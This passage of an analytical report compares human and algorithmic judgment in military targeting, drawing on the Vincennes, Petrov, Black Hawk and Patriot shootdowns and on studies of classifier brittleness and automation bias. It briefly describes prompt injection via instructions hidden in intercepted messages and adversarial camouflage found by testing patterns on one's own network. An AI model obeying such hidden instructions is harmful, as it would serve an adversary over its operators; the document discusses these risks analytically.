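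The aircraft was at about 13,500 feet, in the middle band where altitude alone does little to identify it. Its climb was a better clue, but the crew thought it was descending. Fogarty's report suggested that after hearing the F-14 code, a crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". In Klein's terms, the crew recognised the wrong situation, and the expectations that came with it changed what they saw. Fogarty still concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received.

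Fear of wrongly holding fire may have played a part. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless, and it hit the ship with two missiles. Hutchins and colleagues treat the two disasters as a pair, in which one captain wrongly held fire and the other wrongly fired. A rule that only made crews quicker or slower to shoot would have prevented one disaster but made the other more likely.

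The fourth case involved less urgency. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their radar found two slow, low-flying aircraft. The pilots queried them electronically and got no lasting friendly reply. They then flew past to look, identified the aircraft as Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, about eight minutes after the first radar contact. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died.

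The Air Force's accident investigation found several errors. The helicopters were using the wrong transponder code for the zone, and the fighter pilots had expected no friendly aircraft to be there before them. Controllers in an American radar plane had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighter pilots. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which looked like a Hind's weapons from above, and neither fighter pilot had received recent, adequate training in telling such aircraft apart. The wingman radioed only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

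The pilots did not have to fire when they did, because the helicopters were no danger to the fighters and another pass would have taken a few minutes. The visual check made matters worse because it gave both men more confidence, although neither had the practice that such a check required.

### Skill or luck

Before the missile appeared, Gloucester's crew had watched American jets return without firing at them. If there had been 20 jets, and the crew had fired at each contact with the same probability *f*, the chance of sparing all 20 and then firing at the missile would have been *f*(1 − *f*)<sup>20</sup>. This is at most 1.8 per cent for any value of *f*, so luck is a poor explanation. Riley also had a height reading that distinguished a missile from a jet, so it is hard to say how much his first feeling contributed.

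Klein studied Riley because he had been right, so a different kind of luck is harder to rule out. If a hundred officers act on strong feelings, some will be right, and people will write about those. The officer who told Rogers that the aircraft was an F-14 also seems to have been sure, but he was wrong.

Petrov's decision fits the theory of expert intuition less well than its fame suggests. Neither he nor anyone else had ever seen a real nuclear attack on a warning screen, so he could not have learned to recognise one. He reasoned instead from general knowledge of how an enemy would behave and how new equipment fails, which is a good example of what Cummings calls top-down reasoning. The warning system showed him only launches, and he asked whether they made sense. By his own estimate, however, he might easily have been wrong, so the case is better evidence that the question is worth asking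 than that experts answer it reliably.

The four cases show that people with similar evidence may disagree. David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, had also been following Flight 655 and judged that it was not a threat, though his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gun battle. Because the cases were chosen for their outcomes, they cannot show how often officers are right.

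### What the US Navy learned about stress

The Vincennes disaster led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its early tests put experienced officers into simulated peacekeeping missions close to shore, with little time and many aircraft whose intentions were unclear. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the officers' mistakes. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. The Vincennes crew had made several of these mistakes.

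Morrison and colleagues suspected that the displays were partly to blame, because they showed only current numbers and officers had to remember how those numbers had changed. The team built a prototype display that drew each aircraft's past height and distance as a line, showed which planned responses were due, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment along with the assumptions behind it. The prototype was designed to leave the decision to the officers.

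Eight expert teams tried the prototype, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting. Every team ran four scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in total. The researchers varied the order so that practice and hard scenarios would not favour either set-up. A separate panel of five experts decided which aircraft and ships were critical.

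With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. There was no clear difference by the late check, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing basic data by voice. They did not warn more aircraft or point more targeting radars at them.

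How well a ship copes with ambiguity therefore depends only partly on an officer's skill. The same people, with the same sensors, found the important contacts sooner when the display stored information they would otherwise have had to remember, which in effect gave them more time.

The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but this was not measured. Thirty-two runs are also too few to measure such a rare mistake. Even if no team had fired at a harmless aircraft in any run, the true rate could have been as high as 9 per cent of runs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level and treating the runs as independent.

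### Heller's idealised human

These failures support a complaint by Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that critics compare such weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research, he writes, have found that real people are biased, emotional and physically limited, above all in danger and uncertainty.

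Heller claims that the law of war requires human understanding much less often than critics of autonomous weapons assume. Where it does, he argues, people's limitations undermine the idea that soldiers will apply the law better than machines. He also thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever will, because sensors and AI are improving fast.

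The charge applies only partly to Cummings, who accepts that people often err against moving targets. But her ranking compares computers with experts, and most people who have to decide under fire are not experts by Kahneman and Klein's standard. Evidence of what people can do should include the Vincennes as well as Gloucester.

The best reply to Heller is that he replaces an idealised human with an idealised machine, because he compares the recorded failures of real soldiers with weapons that do not yet exist. This matters because a system that works in a demonstration may fail in the untidy conditions of real use. Schraagen makes this point in *Bounded Autonomy*, although he is arguing against fears of killer robots and not against Heller. He quotes another scholar, Lindsay, who argues that AI depends on large amounts of data and stable collective judgements, and that war destroys both.

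Schraagen's main example is the driverless car, which he says had repeatedly missed its promised dates. The example is now dated, since companies carry paying passengers without drivers in several cities. They achieved this by driving the same streets for years, with a clear record of every crash and nobody trying to deceive the cars. Their success still fits his underlying point, because weapons designers will have few of these advantages.

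Heller's case also contains a tension. He insists that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. If so, people's mistakes would enter earlier, when engineers write the rules without fear or hurry, but also without having seen the target.

Heller is right that critics should compare algorithms with people as they are. But his prediction about which will perform better needs more evidence than a list of human failings.

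### The standard a machine has to meet

A fair test compares the machine with a trained crew that has the best displays available and the same sensors, deadline and traffic. An officer who is always right would be an impossible standard, and a lone, exhausted officer with 1980s screens would be too low a standard, because the Navy's experiment showed that better displays alone can improve a crew's performance.

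Both kinds of error have to count. Let *h* be the share of approaching aircraft that are hostile, *m* the share of hostile ones that get through, and *w* the share of harmless ones that the ship shoots at. With *H* and *F* again as the harms of the two mistakes, the expected harm for each approach is

*hmH* + (1 − *h*)*wF*.

Suppose that missing an attacker and firing at a harmless aircraft do equal harm. A crew misses 10 per cent of attackers and fires at one harmless aircraft in 10,000. A machine misses 2 per cent of attackers but fires at one harmless aircraft in 1,000. If one approaching aircraft in a thousand is hostile, the machine does about five times as much harm as the crew. If half are hostile, as in an all-out war, it does about a fifth as much. A machine could therefore meet the human standard in one war and fall far short of it in another, even if neither the machine nor the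 crew changed.

Nobody has published reliable values of *m* and *w* for human crews facing ambiguous attacks, because real cases are too rare and experiments like the Navy's are too small. Armed forces could estimate them much better by running crews and machines through the same thousands of simulated approaches, most of them harmless. The simulations would need to include situations that neither the crews nor the machines' designers knew about beforehand. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and a test of familiar cases would not measure it.

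Present evidence suggests that expert judgement is more reliable in some cases than in others. When a familiar type of aircraft behaves in a familiar way, a rested crew with good displays is probably hard to beat except on speed and attention. There is little evidence that experts can reliably recognise a rare attack disguised as normal traffic, so a machine that matched them might still not be good enough to use. In cases like Petrov's, a machine would need to match the human habit of asking whether the warning itself makes sense, and the willingness to wait when there is time. The F-15 pilots had time to wait but did not use it.

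## How algorithms fail outside the conditions they were designed for

Cummings calls algorithms brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when conditions differ even slightly from those their designers had in mind. How they fail depends on the software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes through the many systems that people lump together as "military AI" and argues that a criticism of one often does not apply to another.

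A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote. An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into fixed categories. A generative model, such as the language models behind chatbots, produces text or other material by predicting what is likely to come next. Automatic defences such as the Patriot and Phalanx are rule-based and, according to a Hoover Institution essay (2025), contain no AI in the modern sense.

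Wood and colleagues describe how MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir, combines vision models that find vehicles in images, language models that read text, and fixed triggers that raise an alert when the user's conditions hold. If the vision model mislabelled a lorry as a missile launcher, the trigger would still work as intended, and a language model might then write a fluent summary of the supposed threat.

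### A variable that the designers left out

Cummings took the word "brittle" from Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, a study of airline flight planning. They argue that systems are brittle because designers fail to foresee every scenario, simplify the problem on purpose to save time or money, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, and the study tested how well that works.

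Thirty pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground, used a program for rerouting aircraft around bad weather. It came in three versions. In the first, users sketched their own route on a map and the program calculated the fuel and time. The second could also propose a route within limits the user set on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

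In one problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met scattered summer thunderstorms. The program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast showed a gap between them, but such storms are changeable and the two could have merged. The program treated the forecast as fact because its designers had given it no way to represent the chance that the forecast was wrong.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues stress that four of the ten pilots who saw the computer suggest the eastern route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch a route themselves. Several of the pilots who saw the suggestion also looked at the better western route, but rejected it because of some forecast turbulence. They chose the computer's route instead, and showed no sign of having considered how uncertain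 the weather around that route was.

A split of one against four is weak evidence, because one at least that uneven would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the versions made no difference. A simpler problem gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence people. In both versions that could propose a route, nine out of ten pilots accepted one that passed close to a storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched routes, two chose that one and six kept further from the storm. All these routes were acceptable, so the influence did no harm in that case.

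Suggestions sometimes helped. In another problem, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes flew south around a storm, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots who saw a suggestion at the start took the better route, north of the storm.

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder call a system brittle when the right answer depends on something it does not model. They expect every decision-support system to be brittle, because every model simplifies. Their own program, Weasel, helps military analysts work out what an enemy might do. It generates arrangements of enemy units that fit the analyst's assumptions and a set of rules, such as "Cover all avenues of approach", that the analyst can switch off. It looks only for likely plans, so it will not produce a dangerous plan that breaks the assumptions.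 But the team built Weasel partly because experienced analysts also overlook plans, and cling to assumptions after the situation has changed.

When a rule-based program fails, an engineer can read the rules, find the gap and fill it. Finding the gap before the program fails is harder. For example, software that classifies aircraft over a strait might include the airline timetable but omit a religious festival that brings dozens of extra charter flights.

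### Inputs unlike the training data

Training an image classifier is a kind of curve fitting. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with eleven slightly inaccurate measurements of points on a parabola. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the parabola well. Between points that are far apart, no data constrain the curve, so a function as flexible as a neural network can swing widely. A classifier's training images are like these points, and the gaps are the views, backgrounds and weather that few of the images show. Most systems stop learning once they are in use, so a gap remains until engineers retrain the system.

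In 2019 Cummings cited *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), in which Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects and gave the resulting images to a well-known classifier. The classifier recognised the objects in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97 per cent of the poses. For example, it labelled one view of a school bus a punching bag.

Classifiers have improved a great deal since then. In a 2023 comparison of 37 networks, EfficientNet was the best open-source network for unusual poses and failed on 14.5 per cent of random poses. The two tests used different objects, so the difference between their results is not an exact measure of progress.

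Neither figure measures how people would have done. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both people and AI in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made images of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, with no background. For each image, the person or AI chose between two names, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The 24 human participants first saw each image for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern meant to cut short their visual processing. Later they saw the same images for as long as they liked, and took about two seconds on average. Five image classifiers and seven models that handle both images and text took the same test.

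| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as easily as upright ones. The classifiers' average score fell to 67 per cent, about what someone would get by recognising a third of the images and guessing the rest. The same classifiers scored between 91 and 100 per cent on objects turned by only ten degrees, so the artificial images did not cause the drop.

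The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because they had fooled EfficientNet, so the test was harder for networks than ordinary use would be. This explains only part of the gap between networks and people. If the images are typical of the poses EfficientNet gets right and wrong, the five classifiers would average about 76 per cent on random poses, and people would still score close to 100.

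The results for short glimpses bear on both halves of Cummings's argument. At 40 milliseconds people did hardly better than the classifiers, so their advantage depends on having time. But they don't need much, since they recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy at 150 milliseconds and all of it with unlimited time. An officer with ten seconds and a clear picture has plenty of time for this task, but a pilot who glimpses a vehicle between trees may not.

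People also got more from the same image when they had longer to look, whereas each classifier does a fixed amount of processing, and running it again doesn't improve the result. The earlier point that a faster computer extracts no more information from an unchanged image applies to classifiers like these, but less clearly to newer models that can use extra processing steps on a hard question.

The participants were students with nothing at stake, and the researchers excluded wrong answers that a non-specialist might easily mistake for the right one. Decisions to fire weapons often depend on telling such similar things apart. The F-15 pilots over Iraq had much longer than two seconds and still mistook Black Hawk helicopters for Hinds.

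Scores varied widely among the models that combine images and text. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, while Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which was possible because any reply other than the two names counted as wrong. Gemini gave no answer for a few images because of its safety filter, and the researchers left these out of its score. A weapon's designers would have to decide what it should do when its model gives no answer. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and their makers have since replaced them, so the weak scores do not show what current models can do.

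Algorithms can also fail when the terrain changes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical targeting model that learned from images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes how testing can cause such failures. If engineers train a system on images from many climates but adjust it until it passes tests set only in Europe, each adjustment may improve its performance in European fields and worsen it in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images.

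### Confidence that stays high when the answer is wrong

A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly an image favours one category over the others on its list. It need not reflect how familiar the image is. Imagine a very simple classifier that tells tanks from lorries by measuring *x*, the length in metres of whatever sticks out at the front. Suppose training produces this formula:

probability of a tank = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2(*x* − 2.5)</sup>).

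The formula gives a lorry with nothing sticking out a 0.7 per cent probability of being a tank, and a tank with a five-metre gun 99.3 per cent. It gives a lorry carrying a twelve-metre telegraph pole more than 99.9999 per cent. Although the training data contains nothing like the pole, the lorry gets a higher probability than a real tank because the pole puts it further past the dividing line.

Deep networks draw far more complicated boundaries, but they also produce an answer for every input. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that there may be no warning when the input is unfamiliar. Alcorn's classifier, for example, gave the label "punching bag" a confidence of almost 100 per cent.

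Engineers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. According to Stadelmann and colleagues, such methods take computing power and specialist skill, are often missing from commercial systems, and cannot remove the problem.

The results from Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that networks with different designs and training can make the same mistakes. The five classifiers averaged 80 per cent on rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, but 54 per cent on those it had missed. People did about equally well on both. Agreement among such networks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

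A person is likely to provide a more independent check on a network's answer than a second network would, because people and networks make different mistakes. All five classifiers tested mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, though most people recognised it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. With the same viewing time, most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, while every classifier identified it correctly.

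An accurate confidence figure can still give a false sense of security when a system makes many decisions. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a factory inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of images correctly and needs 30 images to check one large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79 per cent. A drone that classified 30 vehicles with the same accuracy would probably mislabel at least one.

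### An enemy who deceives on purpose

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a Pentagon research team that spent six days training a system to detect people by watching US Marines walk around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one dressed up as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box that a human sentry would probably have noticed moving.

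This is an anecdote about one early system, and its engineers could have added examples of somersaults and boxes to the training data. The Marines would then have looked for another trick. The system's accuracy at detecting people walking normally did not indicate how well it would detect people trying to fool it.

Suppose a classifier fails to recognise tanks painted in one of every fifty camouflage patterns. If the enemy paints its tanks without knowing which patterns these are, the classifier will miss about 2 per cent of them. But an enemy that finds one of these patterns can paint it on every tank. It could do this without capturing the classifier, by testing thousands of patterns on its own network. Different networks tend to make the same mistakes, so some patterns that fool the enemy's network would probably fool the classifier too.

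An enemy who knows the fixed rules a program follows can exploit them, as the bomber pilot did by keeping to the civil route. A language model that reads intercepted messages may follow instructions the enemy has hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection.

Deception also works on people, and a good dummy tank may fool both a photo interpreter and a classifier. But a trick that exploits a software flaw can work on every copy of the software at once, until someone updates them all, while a hundred officers are unlikely to share exactly the same weakness.

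### Generative models and the case for a moratorium

A generative model can get a question wrong even when the question contains the answer. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. When asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the correct answer to a well-known riddle with nearly the same wording. The training text had contained many versions of that riddle, so "mother" was the likelier answer. The model also justified its answer by saying that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men.

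A classifier that mislabels a lorry chooses the wrong label from a list, but a generative model can also make up information and give reasons to support it, which engineers call hallucination. For example, the model's summary of the evidence against a target might cite a radio intercept that never happened, and an officer could discover this only by checking the original reports.

In 2025 Cummings called for a prohibition on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether the software is on board or elsewhere. She argued that it should last until people can model and predict hallucinations.

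There is good reason to require that a model's errors be predictable. Commanders could allow for a model that made something up in one report in a thousand, entirely at random, as they allow for dud shells. But if it does so mainly when an unusual event resembles a common one, as in the surgeon puzzle, they can infer little from the average rate about the case in front of them. An enemy might also learn to create such cases.

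Requiring exact predictions of failure would be too strict, since armed forces let officers fire weapons even though nobody can predict exactly when a tired officer will misread a screen. A reasonable version of the condition would require reliable estimates of the weapon's error rate in each type of situation it might meet, including attempts to deceive it.

A prohibition on generative models could also lead to worse choices. In the comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a generative model, came closest to human performance at recognising rotated objects. The image classifiers, which such a prohibition would allow, did much worse. A weapon that used a generative model only to recognise objects might therefore make fewer mistakes than a permitted alternative. Cummings could fairly reply that the test provides almost no evidence about hallucination, because a model choosing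 between two names has little opportunity to invent anything.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for military systems based on how they behave. It would apply to any system that needs machine learning to work, poses risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings, and contributes to decisions about lethal force. This would include both image classifiers and generative models, even if they only advise a person.

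### What driverless cars add

In February 2026 Cummings identified four failures of driverless cars that she expects in weapons: hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures and latent failure modes, which stay hidden until particular circumstances expose them. One of her examples of how such software goes wrong is the Cruise car whose world model lost track of the pedestrian beneath it.

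In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to the company, the front section of the bus was no longer in the car's view, but the car was still using it to predict how the rear would move. The fault had stayed hidden until an unusual combination of bus, angle and traffic revealed it, and only then could engineers correct it.

Cummings concludes that testing AI weapons only in simulation could miss such flaws, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges. She recommends strict governance and testing "rather than outright bans", because AI has so many civilian uses. This differs from her call for a prohibition a year earlier, but the two are compatible if generative models stay out of weapons for now and the testing applies to everything else. Her 2026 paper still describes generative AI, and the "agentic" systems that use it for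 multi-step tasks, as highly unsuitable for weapons.

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their software also has to interpret a changing scene and act on it quickly. But a list of accidents shows only how a system can fail. The cars could still make serious errors less often than human drivers, even if they cause some accidents that no human driver would.

### Whether algorithms can generalise

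Ollikka and colleagues' tests of five classifiers refute Cummings's 2017 statement that data-driven algorithms "cannot generalize". The classifiers had learned largely from photographs, and the computer-generated test images were new to them and somewhat unfamiliar in style. Four still recognised every upright object, and the fifth missed only one.

Gemini 1.5 Flash also recognised rotated objects. Its training data is not public and may have included similar images. If it did, the result is weaker evidence of generalisation, but the ability is just as useful to someone who needs to recognise an overturned lorry. As companies train models on a wider range of situations, fewer situations remain outside their training data.

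Cummings's more careful claim, that nobody can guarantee what a learning system will do with an unfamiliar input, is much better supported. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 100 per cent on upright objects, but one made several times as many mistakes as the other on rotated ones. An army choosing between them on the upright results could not have predicted that difference. Training on more data did not reliably help. The best of the five classifiers had learned from 3.6 billion images but scored only 70 per cent on rotated objects.

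Better generalisation would help a drone mistake fewer farmers' tractors for armoured vehicles. It would help much less in identifying the silent aircraft over the strait, because the aircraft's radar echo is ordinary but fits both an airliner and a bomber. Research on unusual images therefore supports what Cummings says about novelty, but it cannot settle her claims about ambiguity.

### Why success in business may not carry over to war

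In war, even a very capable system may lack the conditions it needs. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of the institutions around it. Companies work within the law and have plenty of data and many chances to train their systems. Wars, by contrast, are rare and unpredictable, information is patchy, and no authority makes both sides follow the same rules.

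Cummings's argument is mostly about what software can do with the evidence it gets. A better algorithm would not fully answer Lindsay's argument, which is about whether war supplies the right evidence.

Lindsay's argument fits some military successes well. Stadelmann and colleagues repeat a claim that a logistics program from the 1991 Gulf War repaid 30 years of Pentagon investment in AI research within a few months. Moving supplies is much like running a civilian business, with known stocks, routes and timetables. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mainly in such orderly settings, and to adopt more formal procedures so that it works. He warns that this could make military organisations too complex to manage.

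His argument goes too far as a forecast. He jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". Simmons-Edler and colleagues list many AI-enabled systems already in use, including Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Russia's Lancet, which flies into its target and can reportedly select it automatically. A long war with many drones produces a lot of footage, which engineers can use to retrain their systems during the fighting. A model can also learn from civilian images what a lorry looks like.

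The footage is much less useful for learning whom it was right to attack, because it may show a lorry exploding but not whether the lorry carried shells or flour.

Human officers also get little clear feedback. They can draw on general knowledge from outside the war, as Petrov did, but language models also learn from a wide range of general text. Lindsay's argument is a strong reason to distrust a system's peacetime record, but a weaker reason to think that officers would judge ambiguous targets better than software.

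## Human supervision and prior certification as remedies

One remedy for software that can fail without warning is to have a person watch it and overrule its mistakes. Another is to test it so thoroughly beforehand that it needs no supervision. In Iraq in 2003, crews were supervising the US Army's Patriot missile defence system when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

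Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on their screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

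The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a hostile missile. Patriot identified such missiles by their flight path and other features, including failure to answer an IFF query. Its settings were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The inquiry thought the settings should have reflected the narrower threat from Iraq.

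The Tornado did not answer IFF queries because its IFF equipment had a fault. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Loading them would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's equipment still worked.

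The crew had about a minute to decide and could check little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Without it, they had the same data the computer used, a flight path and an unanswered query.

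Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

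### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, reports that units stayed in automatic mode after the Tornado shootdown but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

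On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The command centre also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported one too and concluded that it was being targeted. According to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile. Two Patriot missiles were fired, and one of the F/A-18 pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

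According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch and that the military planned no punishment, but Hawley writes that the officer did not intend to fire and that an Army board later recommended a reprimand. According to the official report, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

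Agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the chance of a missile was 1 per cent before any report, and a report was 50 times as likely with a missile as without one. Two independent reports would raise the chance to 96 per cent. If the same interference would trigger both batteries, the second report would add nothing and the chance would be 34 per cent.

Even a probability of 34 per cent might have justified firing. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With 1,000 deaths for *H* and 10 for *F*, the threshold *F*/(*F* + *H*) is about 1 per cent. The 1,000 deaths are a worst case, but they show that a crew protecting many people may rightly fire on weak evidence. Such a crew will sometimes hit friendly aircraft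 unless false alarms become rarer. The crew also has little time to gather better evidence, because one type of Iraqi missile reaches its target in three to four minutes, according to the slides.

### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending and stopped at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same 30 days.

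Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000. But American Patriot units had so few missiles to shoot at that they fired on only 11 occasions, and Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of them.

The Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators who had learned to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly in both exercises and the war, and to improve the sharing of radar tracks between air defence systems. The British recommendations included querying every aircraft's IFF after take-off to check that it worked, and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

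Most of these measures would give crews better information. More authority without it would have done little to protect the Tornado's aircrew, who died after people with the authority to fire used it.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems. A general who asked for his help described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of inactivity, people need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for stressing rote drills over judgement.

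The Army later added such incidents to its courses and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Tighter supervision can also leave a defence unable to fire in time. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting authorisation often takes too long against a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested in an attack.

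### Automation bias in cadets and civilians

In a 2007 report, Hawley blamed the shootings partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in future officers. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

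Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to identify it as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They analysed the five easier rounds separately because participants could see enough in those rounds to check the advice.

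| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the trials in the table, including those in which the AI was right. The adjusted estimate covers only trials with wrong advice and accounts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets were misled by wrong advice about half as often as the public.

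The 44 per cent figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds. That implies about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number of trials in the table. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

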